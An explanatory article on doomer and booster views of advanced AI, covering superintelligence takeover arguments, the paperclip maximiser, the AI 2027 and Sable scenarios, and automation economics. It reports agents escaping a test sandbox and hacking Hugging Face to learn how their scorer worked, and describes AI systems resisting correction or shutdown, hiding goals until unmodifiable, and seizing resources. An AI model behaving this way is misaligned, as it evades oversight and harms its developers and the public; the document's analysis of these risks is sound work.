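# Doomer and booster scenarios for advanced AI, and whether their extremity is a reason to discount them

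## Who are the doomers and boosters, and what outcomes do they describe?

"Doomer" and "booster" are informal names for people on the two loudest sides of the public argument about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A doomer thinks advanced AI is likely enough to kill humanity or permanently disempower it that the risk should govern policy. A booster expects advanced AI to bring very large benefits and wants companies to build it quickly. Opponents often use both words as insults.

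The argument is mostly about two outcomes. In the first, a superintelligence (an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work) is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. It might use the world's resources for worthless ends; the stock example is a machine that makes everything into paperclips. The second is labour displacement on a vast scale, in which people lose paid work because machines do it more cheaply, and either abundance or ruin follows. Both outcomes are extreme, and some people discount them for that reason alone. Discounting can mean giving a scenario a lower probability or giving it less weight in a decision. For example, a government might think a catastrophe quite possible and still decline to plan around it.

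The argument reached the centre of American politics in September 2026. Over the summer, two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had disclosed that their models broke out of test environments and got into real computer systems. In OpenAI's case, swarms of AI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and accused them of "gambling with our lives", as Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reported. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Coxon's warning drew 142 million views on the social network X in about a day and a half, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, and politicians as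 far apart as Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz voiced alarm. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models, though not to halt it (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He cited AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI, and the Hugging Face attack. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. President Trump rejected the idea on 14 September.

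Statements like these may be scenarios or forecasts. A scenario describes a course of events and need not include a probability. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quoted Coxon as writing that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". That gives an outcome and a date, but "could" does not specify a probability. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a probability or a date. Hubinger came closer to a forecast when he put his personal odds of AI killing humanity in the next decade above 10 percent, as Axios reported.

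A number like Hubinger's is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim on a scale from 0 to 1. The credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe is nicknamed p(doom), but people who quote one don't always mean the same event. Musk puts the chance of AI "going bad" at 10 to 20 percent, according to The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*. That figure resembles Hubinger's but has no deadline and doesn't specify what "bad" includes, so comparing the two reveals little about whether the men agree. In a follow-up dated November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei also objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology. A p(doom) therefore includes a guess about how people will act.

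The outcome space is the set of all the ways things could turn out, including ways nobody has thought of, so any list of scenarios is only a sample of it.

### The camps and their members

After the events of September, the press published guides to the two camps. The news agency AFP, in a guide that The Standard ran as *Doomers and boosters*, said most doomers worked at AI companies, in universities, or both. Its examples are Amodei; Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, computer scientists who led the warnings after ChatGPT's release in 2022; Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. Its boosters are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen; the former White House AI adviser David Sacks; Garry Tan of the startup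 incubator Y Combinator; Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that most AI firms use; and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and thinks their fears are overblown. AFP placed Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Altman's OpenAI in a cautious middle group.

The New York Times instead sorted executives by the policy they want, with a separate category for people whose positions had changed. Altman signed a statement on the risk of extinction in 2023. By mid-2025 he was calling progress gradual and manageable, and in September 2026 he said it might be time to slow down. Musk has called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons and has also founded a company to build it.

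*The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, divides the debate into several camps rather than two. "Effective accelerationists" and the "tech right" both want AI developed quickly, but the tech right also wants American dominance over China. "Safetyists" such as Hinton do research and campaign for regulation, while effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to maximise humanity's long-term welfare, mostly fund such work. A populist right around the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon fears for jobs and traditional values. An AI ethics camp, which includes the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, wants attention paid to harms that AI already causes, such as biased hiring software and mass surveillance. Some of these placements are debatable. For example, Yudkowsky and Amodei both appear under effective altruism, though they want very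 different things.

Hardly anyone on these lists calls themselves a doomer. McQue notes that other factions apply the word derisively to effective altruists, and Sacks speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Amodei, AFP's leading example of a doomer inside the industry, uses the word against others. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, in January 2026, he told readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that this was a slur against anyone much more worried than Amodei. In an essay eight months later, Amodei complained that Anthropic was also accused of "doomerism" for advocating regulation. The same essay opens with his belief that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and create "a world of abundance",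 so on expected benefits he is as much a booster as anyone in AFP's opposing camp.

People outside both camps are also hard to classify. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer an alternative to both utopian and dystopian visions in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and remain under human control. Narayanan also rejects the label "sceptic", saying in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* that he expects a transformation perhaps on the scale of the industrial revolutions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but he does not trust Amodei, whose company is winning that race, to set the pace.

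In 2023, a post on the forum LessWrong, *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, tried to clarify these categories by adding a third side, "realists", whose main worry is what powerful humans will do with AI. Any two sides can then agree against the third. Doomers and realists agree that boosters play down serious risks. Realists and boosters agree that extinction should not be a big worry at present. Boosters and doomers agree that progress is very fast, and that AI able to match people across most tasks may be only years away. The post used this to explain a public debate in which LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued together against Bengio and Tegmark. LeCun saw technical problems that engineers would solve, whereas Mitchell doubted that AI could pose an existential threat in the near term. One commenter noted that the post had left out Altman,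 Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who hold that AI is very dangerous and that it will save us all if we get it right. Another reader proposed a two-by-two grid, which was an improvement because the confusion comes from putting several independent questions on one scale.

### What the outcomes differ on

The labels "doomer" and "booster" describe whether a person is fearful or hopeful about advanced AI, and whether they want its development to go slower or faster. The outcomes differ in how capable AI becomes, whether humans keep control of it, and who gets the gains, and a person's attitude doesn't determine any of these.

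*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) classifies views mainly by what they predict about capability and control. Under the dominance doctrine, AI takes over AI research, so even a small lead keeps growing and rivals can never catch up. The leader then uses its systems to develop weapons and defences that neutralise every opponent cheaply. The extinction doctrine largely shares this picture of rapid progress, but its adherents disagree with the dominance doctrine about control, because they think nobody is on track to have working methods for controlling a superintelligence by the time one exists. Under the replacement doctrine, AI does some or most of the work that people do now, but it neither causes extinction nor gives one country a weapon that lets it prevail over all the rest. Amadori and colleagues find this last group the most mixed,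 ranging from great optimism to pessimism. Much of that range arises because people who agree about capability and control can still disagree about who will get the money.

*Five Worlds of AI* (2023), an older and better-known list by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, divides the outcomes differently. In AI-Fizzle, progress in the technology stalls. In Futurama it brings great advances, and in AI-Dystopia great harm, but civilisation stays recognisable in both. It becomes unrecognisable in the other two worlds: in Singularia, autonomous AIs act as benevolent gods, and in Paperclipalypse, AI causes human extinction or something like it. The table compares the main outcomes on the three questions and matches each to the nearest of the five worlds.

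| Outcome | How capable AI becomes | Who has control | Who gets the gains | Nearest of the five worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | Progress stops early | Humans | Little to share | AI-Fizzle |
| Gradual change | Comparable to electricity, over decades | Humans | Depends on institutions | Futurama or AI-Dystopia |
| Shared abundance | Does most paid work | Humans | Most people | Futurama |
| Concentrated wealth | Does most paid work | Humans, chiefly the owners | The owners | AI-Dystopia |
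| Dominance | Superintelligence | The first state or company to build it | That state or company | AI-Dystopia, roughly |
| Benevolent superintelligence | Superintelligence | The AI | People in general | Singularia |
| Loss of control | Superintelligence | The AI | No human | Paperclipalypse |

The shared abundance and concentrated wealth scenarios assume the same machines and differ mainly in who owns the proceeds. The dominance and loss of control scenarios likewise share a technology but differ in whether its builders can steer it. Singularia is unusual because humans give up control and still do well, so losing control need not lead to disaster. It differs from Paperclipalypse in alignment, meaning whether the AI's goals happen to be good for people.

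The five worlds fit the table loosely because Aaronson and Barak divide outcomes by whether AI fizzles, whether civilisation recognisably continues, and whether the result is good or bad. They don't classify outcomes separately by control or ownership. A future in which one state rules the rest with the help of an obedient superintelligence is certainly bad, but it fits poorly in a world that is supposed to remain recognisable. The fizzle category is also narrower than it sounds. LessWrong's *AI-Fizzle* entry limits it to futures in which AI matters less than the industrial revolution or the computer revolution did, so it excludes Narayanan's slow transformation.

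Aaronson and Barak did not claim to cover every outcome. They took the format from Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five worlds corresponding to the possible answers to some open problems in computational complexity. Which of Impagliazzo's worlds we live in is already a mathematical fact, even if nobody knows the answer. The effects of AI also depend on discoveries, laws and social choices, and Aaronson and Barak allow that humanity could move from one world to another. They deliberately concentrated on extreme cases and assigned no probabilities, although forecasters have since supplied some in Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024). A critic in the LessWrong discussion *Five Worlds of AI by Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak* complained that the example they chose for each category was far from the others. The complaint has some merit, because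 a reader who sees only the five scenarios could easily forget the mixed futures between them and mistake the extremity of the list for a finding about AI.

### Why job loss fits neither camp

Some of the plainest predictions of mass unemployment come from boosters, who see it as a sign of success. The New Republic's *How Big Tech Is Ruining the Dream of AI* recalls that in 1999 the futurist Ray Kurzweil foresaw "almost no human employment in production, agriculture, and transportation". He expected that machines would by then be providing food, shelter and security, and that people would be on their way to merging with a higher form of intelligence. Narayanan says that many technology and business leaders still predict that AI will make human labour unnecessary, and that some of them also predict the end of money.

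According to McQue, the booster Andreessen argued in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that earlier waves of automation created more jobs than they destroyed and that fears of mass unemployment are overstated. Huang has clashed publicly with Amodei over this issue. Amodei lists "serious economic disruption" among the risks of AI in the essay where he promises abundance and faster growth.

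The people who fear job loss most openly often have little else in common. Bannon campaigns against job loss from the right. Sanders attacks AI from the left as a tool of "oligarchs", and he proposes sharing the gains through a one-time 50 percent tax on leading AI firms, paid into a public wealth fund. Mitchell ranked lost jobs above extinction in the 2023 debate because she thought they were the more immediate danger.

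These people disagree about two separate questions. Andreessen and Kurzweil disagree about what will happen to the demand for human work. Kurzweil and Bannon could accept the same forecast about jobs and still disagree about what will happen to the people who lose them. According to Amadori and colleagues, even those who would automate the most under the replacement doctrine expect humans to stay in the economy as owners of capital and as consumers. A person who owns no capital would need some other source of income to be a consumer.

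## How could a superintelligent system turn the world's resources to worthless ends?

People who fear loss of control argue that a superintelligence might kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, possibly one that no human would value. Their argument combines four claims. First, intelligence does not determine goals, so a very capable system could have a worthless one. Second, nearly any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and keep running. Third, developers train AI systems to behave in certain ways but cannot be sure what goals result. Fourth, a system strong enough to overcome human opposition would use matter and energy, including what people need to live, for its own ends.

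### Four claims about goals and power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the first claim the orthogonality thesis in his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. As *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, an essay in the newsletter Notes from the Circus, points out, Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, or skill at finding means to an end. The thesis is hard to deny on that definition, because an agent's skill at finding means does not determine which ends it pursues.

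A system could know exactly what humans value and have no inclination to bring it about, so even great wisdom might not lead it to reject a worthless goal. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, accepted that a superintelligence could surpass people at moral reasoning, but he thought its designers would still have to supply its motives. This claim concerns only what is possible, and a person can accept it while thinking that worthless goals are very unlikely in practice.

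Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. Bostrom's list includes staying in operation, keeping the same final goal, becoming more capable and acquiring resources. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* describes a system whose only goal is to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers. Such a system might convert all the mass it could reach into computer processors. It would also have reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, since it could not then work on the problem.

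Bostrom argued in 2003 that a superintelligence would keep its top goal. Suppose that goal is X, and the system considers changing itself to pursue Y instead. It judges the change by its current goal, and because pursuing Y would make X less likely, it leaves itself as it is. Bostrom presented this as good news, because a superintelligence that started out friendly would stay friendly. But by the same reasoning, a system with a bad goal would have a reason to resist correction. Bostrom limited the argument to systems with a clearly identifiable top goal, and he noted that humans may not have one.

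The pressure to gather resources can also be weak, depending on how far ahead the system plans, what it could gain and what it would risk. A system whose goal covers only the next five minutes has little reason to buy land, and theft offers little to a system that predicts its owners would catch it.

Developers make modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers inside a system until its outputs score well, rather than by writing goals into it line by line. The score measures behaviour, so three systems might do equally well in training and behave very differently afterwards: one that tries to help users, one that tries to get high ratings, and one that gives helpful answers only while its developers can still modify it.

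Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put this problem at the centre of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare training to evolution, which favoured humans who left surviving descendants but produced a species that likes sweet food and eventually invented sucralose, a sweetener with no calories. Someone who knew only what evolution had selected for would have struggled to predict that. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to have similarly strange results. In one of their examples, a company trains a chatbot to delight its users. Once the chatbot has enough power to choose, it might prefer artificial conversation partners that produce the signs of delight using fewer resources than people do.

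Yudkowsky and Soares do not think it matters whether such a machine would really want anything. The chess program Stockfish defends its pieces and punishes mistakes whether or not we describe it as wanting to win, and a human opponent can expect to lose without being able to predict its moves. *Consciousness Still Matters*, an essay in The Hinternet, argues instead that whether an AI has real wants affects what it will do, and that much of their book's argument makes sense only if machines become conscious. Stockfish is good evidence that a program can defeat people without being conscious. It is weaker evidence about goals in the wider world, because it plays within the rules of chess and does nothing to get itself a faster computer.

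The remaining claim is that such a system could be powerful enough to take control of the world's resources. Bostrom supposed in 2003 that the first superintelligence might have no rivals, because it would plan better than people and quickly develop new technologies, including weapons that could disarm a nuclear state. It could kill, persuade or block its opponents. Even a system on an isolated computer might talk its handlers into releasing it. He also thought the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence could take days, which would leave little time to notice a mistake.

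Bostrom has compared humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate depends on what humans do. *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* objects that this comparison depicts helplessness without establishing which abilities would cause it. The objection is fair, because a takeover would probably require a system to run a factory, hide its activities and survive when people cut its power, and "smarter than us" does not specify whether it could do any of these.

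### The paperclip maximiser

Bostrom's 2003 paper uses paperclips in two examples. The first shows that an artificial mind need not have humanlike motives. A superintelligence could have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. The second describes an accident in which well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

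Bostrom also described a less obvious failure, in which a superintelligence creates a world that looks desirable now but has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing. Even so, the paper that gave doomers their best-known image reaches something close to a booster's conclusion. He recommended building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", partly because it could protect people from other dangers such as weapons based on nanotechnology.

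In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished two forms of this accident. In the first, a system satisfies the wording of its goal in a way its designers would hate. For example, a machine with the goal of making people smile might paralyse their facial muscles into permanent grins. In the second, a system covers everything in reach with infrastructure for a goal that sounds harmless. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in 2008 about a system that ends up "tiling the galaxy with tiny smiling faces". Smiles are normally a sign of happiness, but not when a machine can manufacture them directly.

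According to *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), an encyclopedia-style entry, paperclips were chosen as the example because nobody is likely to build a paperclip maximizer and because the goal has little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. Many readers have taken the example to mean that people must word their instructions to an AI carefully.

Yudkowsky has since said that he meant a different scenario, in which the developers try to give the system a sensible goal but training produces another one. The system can best satisfy that goal by making vast numbers of tiny molecular shapes that happen to resemble paperclips. Researchers call this a failure of inner alignment, because the system acquired a goal that its developers never specified. In the popular version, the developers specified the wrong goal, which is called a failure of outer alignment.

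The popular version has become less convincing since language models arrived, because a current chatbot asked to order paperclips will understand that the user doesn't want an unlimited number. Yudkowsky's version is harder to dismiss on these grounds, since a system can understand a request and still have a different goal. But his version depends more heavily on the claim that training leaves goals uncertain, so a critic who thinks training usually produces roughly the intended goals has little reason to fear it.

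### Would a modest goal be safe?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that giving the machine a goal it can finish might not solve the problem. Suppose a system scores 1 if at least a million paperclips exist and 0 otherwise. It has made what it takes to be a million, but there is one chance in a thousand that it miscounted, so its expected score is 0.999. It could still raise that score by using more resources to recount the paperclips or make extra ones.

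It could count again and make any paperclips that turned out to be missing. If a recount would catch nine out of ten possible shortfalls, it would cut the chance of failure from 0.001 to 0.0001 and raise the expected score to 0.9999. The gain is only 0.0009, but the score doesn't penalise the use of steel, electricity or land, so recounting is better than stopping, however much of them it uses. A further recount with better instruments might add 0.00009, and the one after that 0.000009. The gains keep shrinking but never reach zero, because the system never becomes completely certain.

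Now suppose that the system subtracts a penalty from its score for each recount. The table shows when another recount is worthwhile for two sizes of penalty.

| Recounts done | Chance of success | Gain from one more | Worth it at a cost of 0.0001? | Worth it at a cost of 0.000001? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 0.0009 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 99.99% | 0.00009 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 99.999% | 0.000009 | No | Yes |
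| 3 | 99.9999% | 0.0000009 | No | No |

The system stops after one recount when the penalty for recounting is higher, and after three when it is lower. Adding a penalty to the score can therefore make stopping the best choice, which it never was under the original score.

But the penalty for using resources has to cover everything people care about. If using electricity lowers the system's score and using land does not, the earlier reasoning still applies to land. The penalty must also exceed the benefit as the project grows. Suppose the score had no upper limit and rose by 1 for every paperclip, while using a bar of steel lowered it by 0.5 and yielded ten paperclips. The system would do best by using all the steel there is. Even a well-designed formula helps only if the system adopts it as a goal, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training can ensure this.

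Developers could instead tell the system to accept any plan with at least a 99 percent chance of success. Bostrom objected that this rule permits a modest plan but doesn't require one. A plan to cover a continent with paperclip factories would also meet the threshold.

A limited goal makes a system more cautious when it could lose. Suppose the machine considers seizing control of the world so that nobody can interfere with its counting. Winning would make its success certain, but if it failed, people would melt down every paperclip. If it already has a 99.9 percent chance of success without seizing control, it should make the attempt only if its chance of winning is higher than that.

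A system that values every additional paperclip would take far worse odds. The Earth has enough mass for roughly 10^27 one-gram paperclips. If such a system has a million paperclips and would otherwise make no more, the gamble is worth taking at any chance of winning above about 1 in 10^21. So a ceiling on the score can deter a system that might lose, but it protects much less against one that is nearly certain to win.

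### The book and the scenario of 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares devote the middle part of their book to a story about a fictional AI called Sable. It illustrates one way a superintelligence could defeat humanity, though they don't claim to know how it would happen. Sable copies itself out of the company that built it, obtains money and human helpers, and eventually releases an engineered disease. As people die, machines take over their work, and Sable no longer needs a human economy. Its final goals have little to do with what its makers intended. The story shows how these events could follow from one another, but it can't establish that training would produce those goals or that Sable's plan would work.

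*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, tells a similar story with dates and more politics. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*. A fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research, and a Chinese rival is only months behind. OpenBrain's researchers then find evidence that their best model is working against them. The scenario has two endings. In the "slowdown" ending, the company returns to a safer design and humans stay in control. In the "race" ending, it continues for fear of losing its lead.

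In that second ending, the suspect model designs its successor to serve its own goals instead of the company's rules. The successor behaves well, earns the trust of political leaders, and strikes a deal with its Chinese counterpart. The two systems then build a joint successor called Consensus-1, which both governments believe will enforce peace between them. For a while the results are very good. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, by the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), quotes the scenario's description of cures for most diseases and "an end to poverty". Meanwhile, Consensus-1 covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it decides that the remaining humans are too much of an impediment, kills most of them with biological weapons, and hunts down survivors with drones.

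The system in this story has a messy set of goals produced by its training, including a strong drive to succeed at tasks and push research forward, rather than a single goal such as making paperclips. Near the end of the story, it keeps engineered creatures, distantly related to humans, in office-like surroundings where they approve of everything it does. This detail may be there because a system rewarded for human approval might value an easily produced imitation of it.

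Pinker points out that when AI 2027 was published, its forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year for very advanced AI to arrive, although their median estimates were somewhat later. Human extinction comes in 2030 in the story. AI 2027 presents its scenario as a concrete example of a general danger, and each extra detail makes that exact course of events less likely.

### The exchange between Pinker and Alexander

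In September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate after Pinker used social media to criticise claims about existential risk. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined because he considers formal debates a "spectator sport" and a bad way to find the truth. He repeated his view that most doomer scenarios are preposterous, giving as his first example the paperclip maximiser that uses people's bodies as raw material. Alexander answered his arguments soon afterwards, and Pinker published a much longer reply in November. They disagree about several parts of the case for loss of control.

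One dispute is over whether intelligence is a single quantity. Pinker thinks doomers treat it as a substance that increases from animals to dull humans, clever humans and then AI, until it becomes something like omniscience. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it is limited by what it can learn about the world, much of which it can learn only through observation and experiment.

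Alexander replies that he relies only on the common-sense observation that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He argues that if the same process continues, some later model will exceed humans. He notes that in 2022 the critic Gary Marcus pointed out that language models failed to add one trophy to two, and Pinker doubted that larger models would fix such failures. GPT-4 added them easily. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no reason to expect it to stop just below the human level.

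Alexander also argues that mental abilities rise together. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise as a general factor called g. He cites similar findings in rats and primates. For AI, he cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that one factor explains about 80 percent of the variation in models' scores across very different tests. Pinker objects that intelligence has many dimensions, and Alexander replies that size does too. A snake can be longer than a person but much thinner, yet a cruise ship is bigger than a person on any reasonable view.

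Others besides Alexander have pressed this question in 2026. The philosopher Tim Crane rejects the idea of a scale in an interview with Arnold (2026), *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, by Notes from the Circus, objects to AI forecasters ranking models by school grade, from preschooler to clever high school student. It argues that grades form a scale only if the distance between them lies along a single dimension, and that human children just happen to pass through those stages in order.

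Alexander has the better evidence on the narrow question. Several generations of AI systems have improved across most tests at once, and Pinker has conceded that he underestimated what language models could do, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese summary of his letter. Yet a factor that explains most of the variation in test scores covers only the abilities that the tests measure, and no test measures the ability to take over a country. Pinker's point about experiments also holds, because even a brilliant designer of viruses must find out whether a virus works. The need for experiments would slow a takeover more than prevent it. In *AI 2027*, for instance, the machines have years of access to laboratories because humans trust them.

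People also disagree about whether a very capable system would single-mindedly pursue one goal. IT之家 adds a note to its report that the paperclip scenario assumes it would. Pinker disputed that assumption in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, arguing that weighing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means are part of intelligence, not extras that engineers might forget to install. He concluded that a machine clever enough to convert the planet into paperclips would be too clever to misunderstand the request.

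Bostrom had already answered part of this in 2014. In his example, the AI understands that its programmers meant something else, but that understanding doesn't change the final goal they mistakenly gave it. Pinker is right, however, that real systems may have many goals that they trade off against each other. Alexander's own scenario involves such a system, and it still kills everyone because none of its goals includes the survival of actual people.

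If even one of its goals gave some weight to people, the result could be different. A superintelligence with the resources of the solar system could keep humanity alive with a tiny share of them. Yudkowsky replied to a version of this argument in a 2024 essay. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, but he noted that a man with $170 billion doesn't give a stranger $77 merely because it is an equally tiny share of his wealth. This is a good reply if the system is wholly indifferent to people. If it cares about them slightly, it matters a great deal that the share is so small, but whether training would instil even that much care is an open question.

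Pinker's most familiar criticism is that doomers confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. He argues that clever people are sometimes power-hungry because humans evolved by competing for status and mates, but engineers have no reason to build that drive into a machine. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, a 2022 Alignment Forum discussion, a commenter quotes Pinker's phrase about an intelligent tool developing an "alpha-male lust for domination". Other readers respond that Pinker has missed the argument, perhaps because he hasn't read about instrumental convergence or the orthogonality thesis.

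The two sides are closer here than those comments imply. Pinker's claim that intelligence brings no particular desire with it is nearly the same as the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom and Yudkowsky agree that a machine need not enjoy power, but they think it would seek power as a means, as a person with no interest in money may still need some to build a hospital. The disagreement is over how strongly ordinary goals would push an AI towards control. A system that plans over decades and could win would have a strong reason to seek control, because more control would improve its expected score. One that carries out short tasks under supervision might have almost no reason to seek power. Developers do not choose goals at random, so counting how many possible goals favour power, as some theorists do, does not settle the matter.

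### The incidents of July 2026

IT之家 reports that Pinker takes some AI dangers seriously, including bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without adequate constraints. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was an example of the last. OpenAI had placed a large number of agents in a test environment that was supposed to isolate them. Singal writes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that the agents escaped, communicated in ways OpenAI had not anticipated, and hacked both Hugging Face and OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it.

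The agents seem to have been trying to do well on the test. Yascha Mounk says in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All* that they went onto the internet for solutions and hints. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident and reported in August 2026 that the agents' main aim appeared to be learning how the test's scorer worked, more than stealing the answers. On either account, the agents broke into another company without being asked, because doing so was useful for another goal.

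This incident supports part of the case for loss of control. Doomers have long held, as Singal notes, that an AI can do harm without malice, and the agents apparently had none. Access to more computers and cooperation with other agents helped them with a narrow task, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale. It also casts doubt on the idea that a company would quickly notice if its systems escaped.

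The attack is much weaker evidence about the agent's goals. An agent might attack the computers that hold the scorer because it is trying to maximise its score, or merely because it has learned to keep trying when a problem is hard. The second kind of agent may have no goal that lasts beyond the task. Both would behave alike during the test but could behave very differently if they ever had real power. We can't tell from the attack alone which kind OpenAI had built.

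The agents also did not show that they could defeat people who were trying to stop them. OpenAI contained them once it knew about the attack, and they had no factories, weapons or independent supply of electricity. Jerry Kaplan, an AI expert who teaches at Stanford, told Mounk that extinction by AI is in the same category as aliens landing tomorrow, and he denies that the incident should change this. The comparison is too dismissive, because AI agents have already broken into a company's servers. But to go from hacking a software platform to controlling the world's resources, a system would need abilities that the agents of July 2026 did not demonstrate and goals that last much longer than a test.

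## How could AI displace most human labour, and would abundance follow?

Even a perfectly obedient AI system could put people out of work by doing their jobs more cheaply. The case for mass displacement therefore depends less on the goals of AI systems than on how much of each job they can do, what they cost to run, and whether people can find other work.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists often study automation with a model that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed, in which a job is a bundle of tasks. A bookkeeper, for example, records invoices, checks for errors and explains the accounts to clients. Employers give each task to a worker or a machine, whichever does it more cheaply. When a machine takes over a task, the income from that task goes to the machine's owner instead of the worker. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this displacement.

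Displacement doesn't always reduce the total demand for labour. If software makes bookkeeping cheaper, more small firms may pay for it, and existing customers have money left to spend on other things. New tasks also appear, such as maintaining the software. In the United States, new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987, but from 1987 to 2017, before language models arrived, only about one appeared for every two automated (Acemoglu and Restrepo, cited in Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*).

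New tasks might create no jobs for people if AI learned them as fast as they appeared. A weaver displaced by a power loom could move to a job the loom couldn't do, but a sufficiently general AI system might be able to do that job too. This is the main reason to think AI could differ from earlier machines, which prompted many false alarms about mass unemployment. Even if new tasks suited people, they could arrive too slowly or need skills that displaced workers don't have.

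A job can survive even if AI takes over most of its tasks. Amodei argued in May 2026 that if AI does 90 percent of a job, people concentrate on the remaining 10 percent and produce about ten times as much (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). But they all keep their jobs only if customers want ten times as much of what they make, and only while AI can't do the last 10 percent.

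### How much would AI raise productivity?

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) used the task model to estimate AI's effect on total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The estimate relies on Hulten's theorem, which implies that, for small changes, the economy-wide gain is roughly the share of the economy that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving there.

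Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists the inputs to the 2024 version of Acemoglu's paper. About 20 percent of tasks are exposed to AI, and firms could profitably automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. The average saving on these is 27 percent of labour costs, which comes to about 1.2 percent of labour costs across the economy (0.046 × 0.27). If labour makes up about 57 percent of production costs, the result is Acemoglu's total saving of 0.71 percent of those costs over ten years, or 0.07 percent a year.

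Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the evidence on savings comes from tasks that are easy for AI to learn. He calls a task easy if it has a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and result. Finding the cause of a patient's cough is hard, because the right answer depends on a lot of context and it may take months to learn whether the diagnosis was right. When he allows for hard tasks, his estimate falls below 0.53 percent.

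In *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, Shenk (2026) describes the main objection to this distinction: difficulty is a continuum, and AI is steadily managing harder tasks. Shenk mentions that AI passes medical licensing exams. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because an exam has an answer key, which makes it easy in Acemoglu's sense even if few people can pass it.

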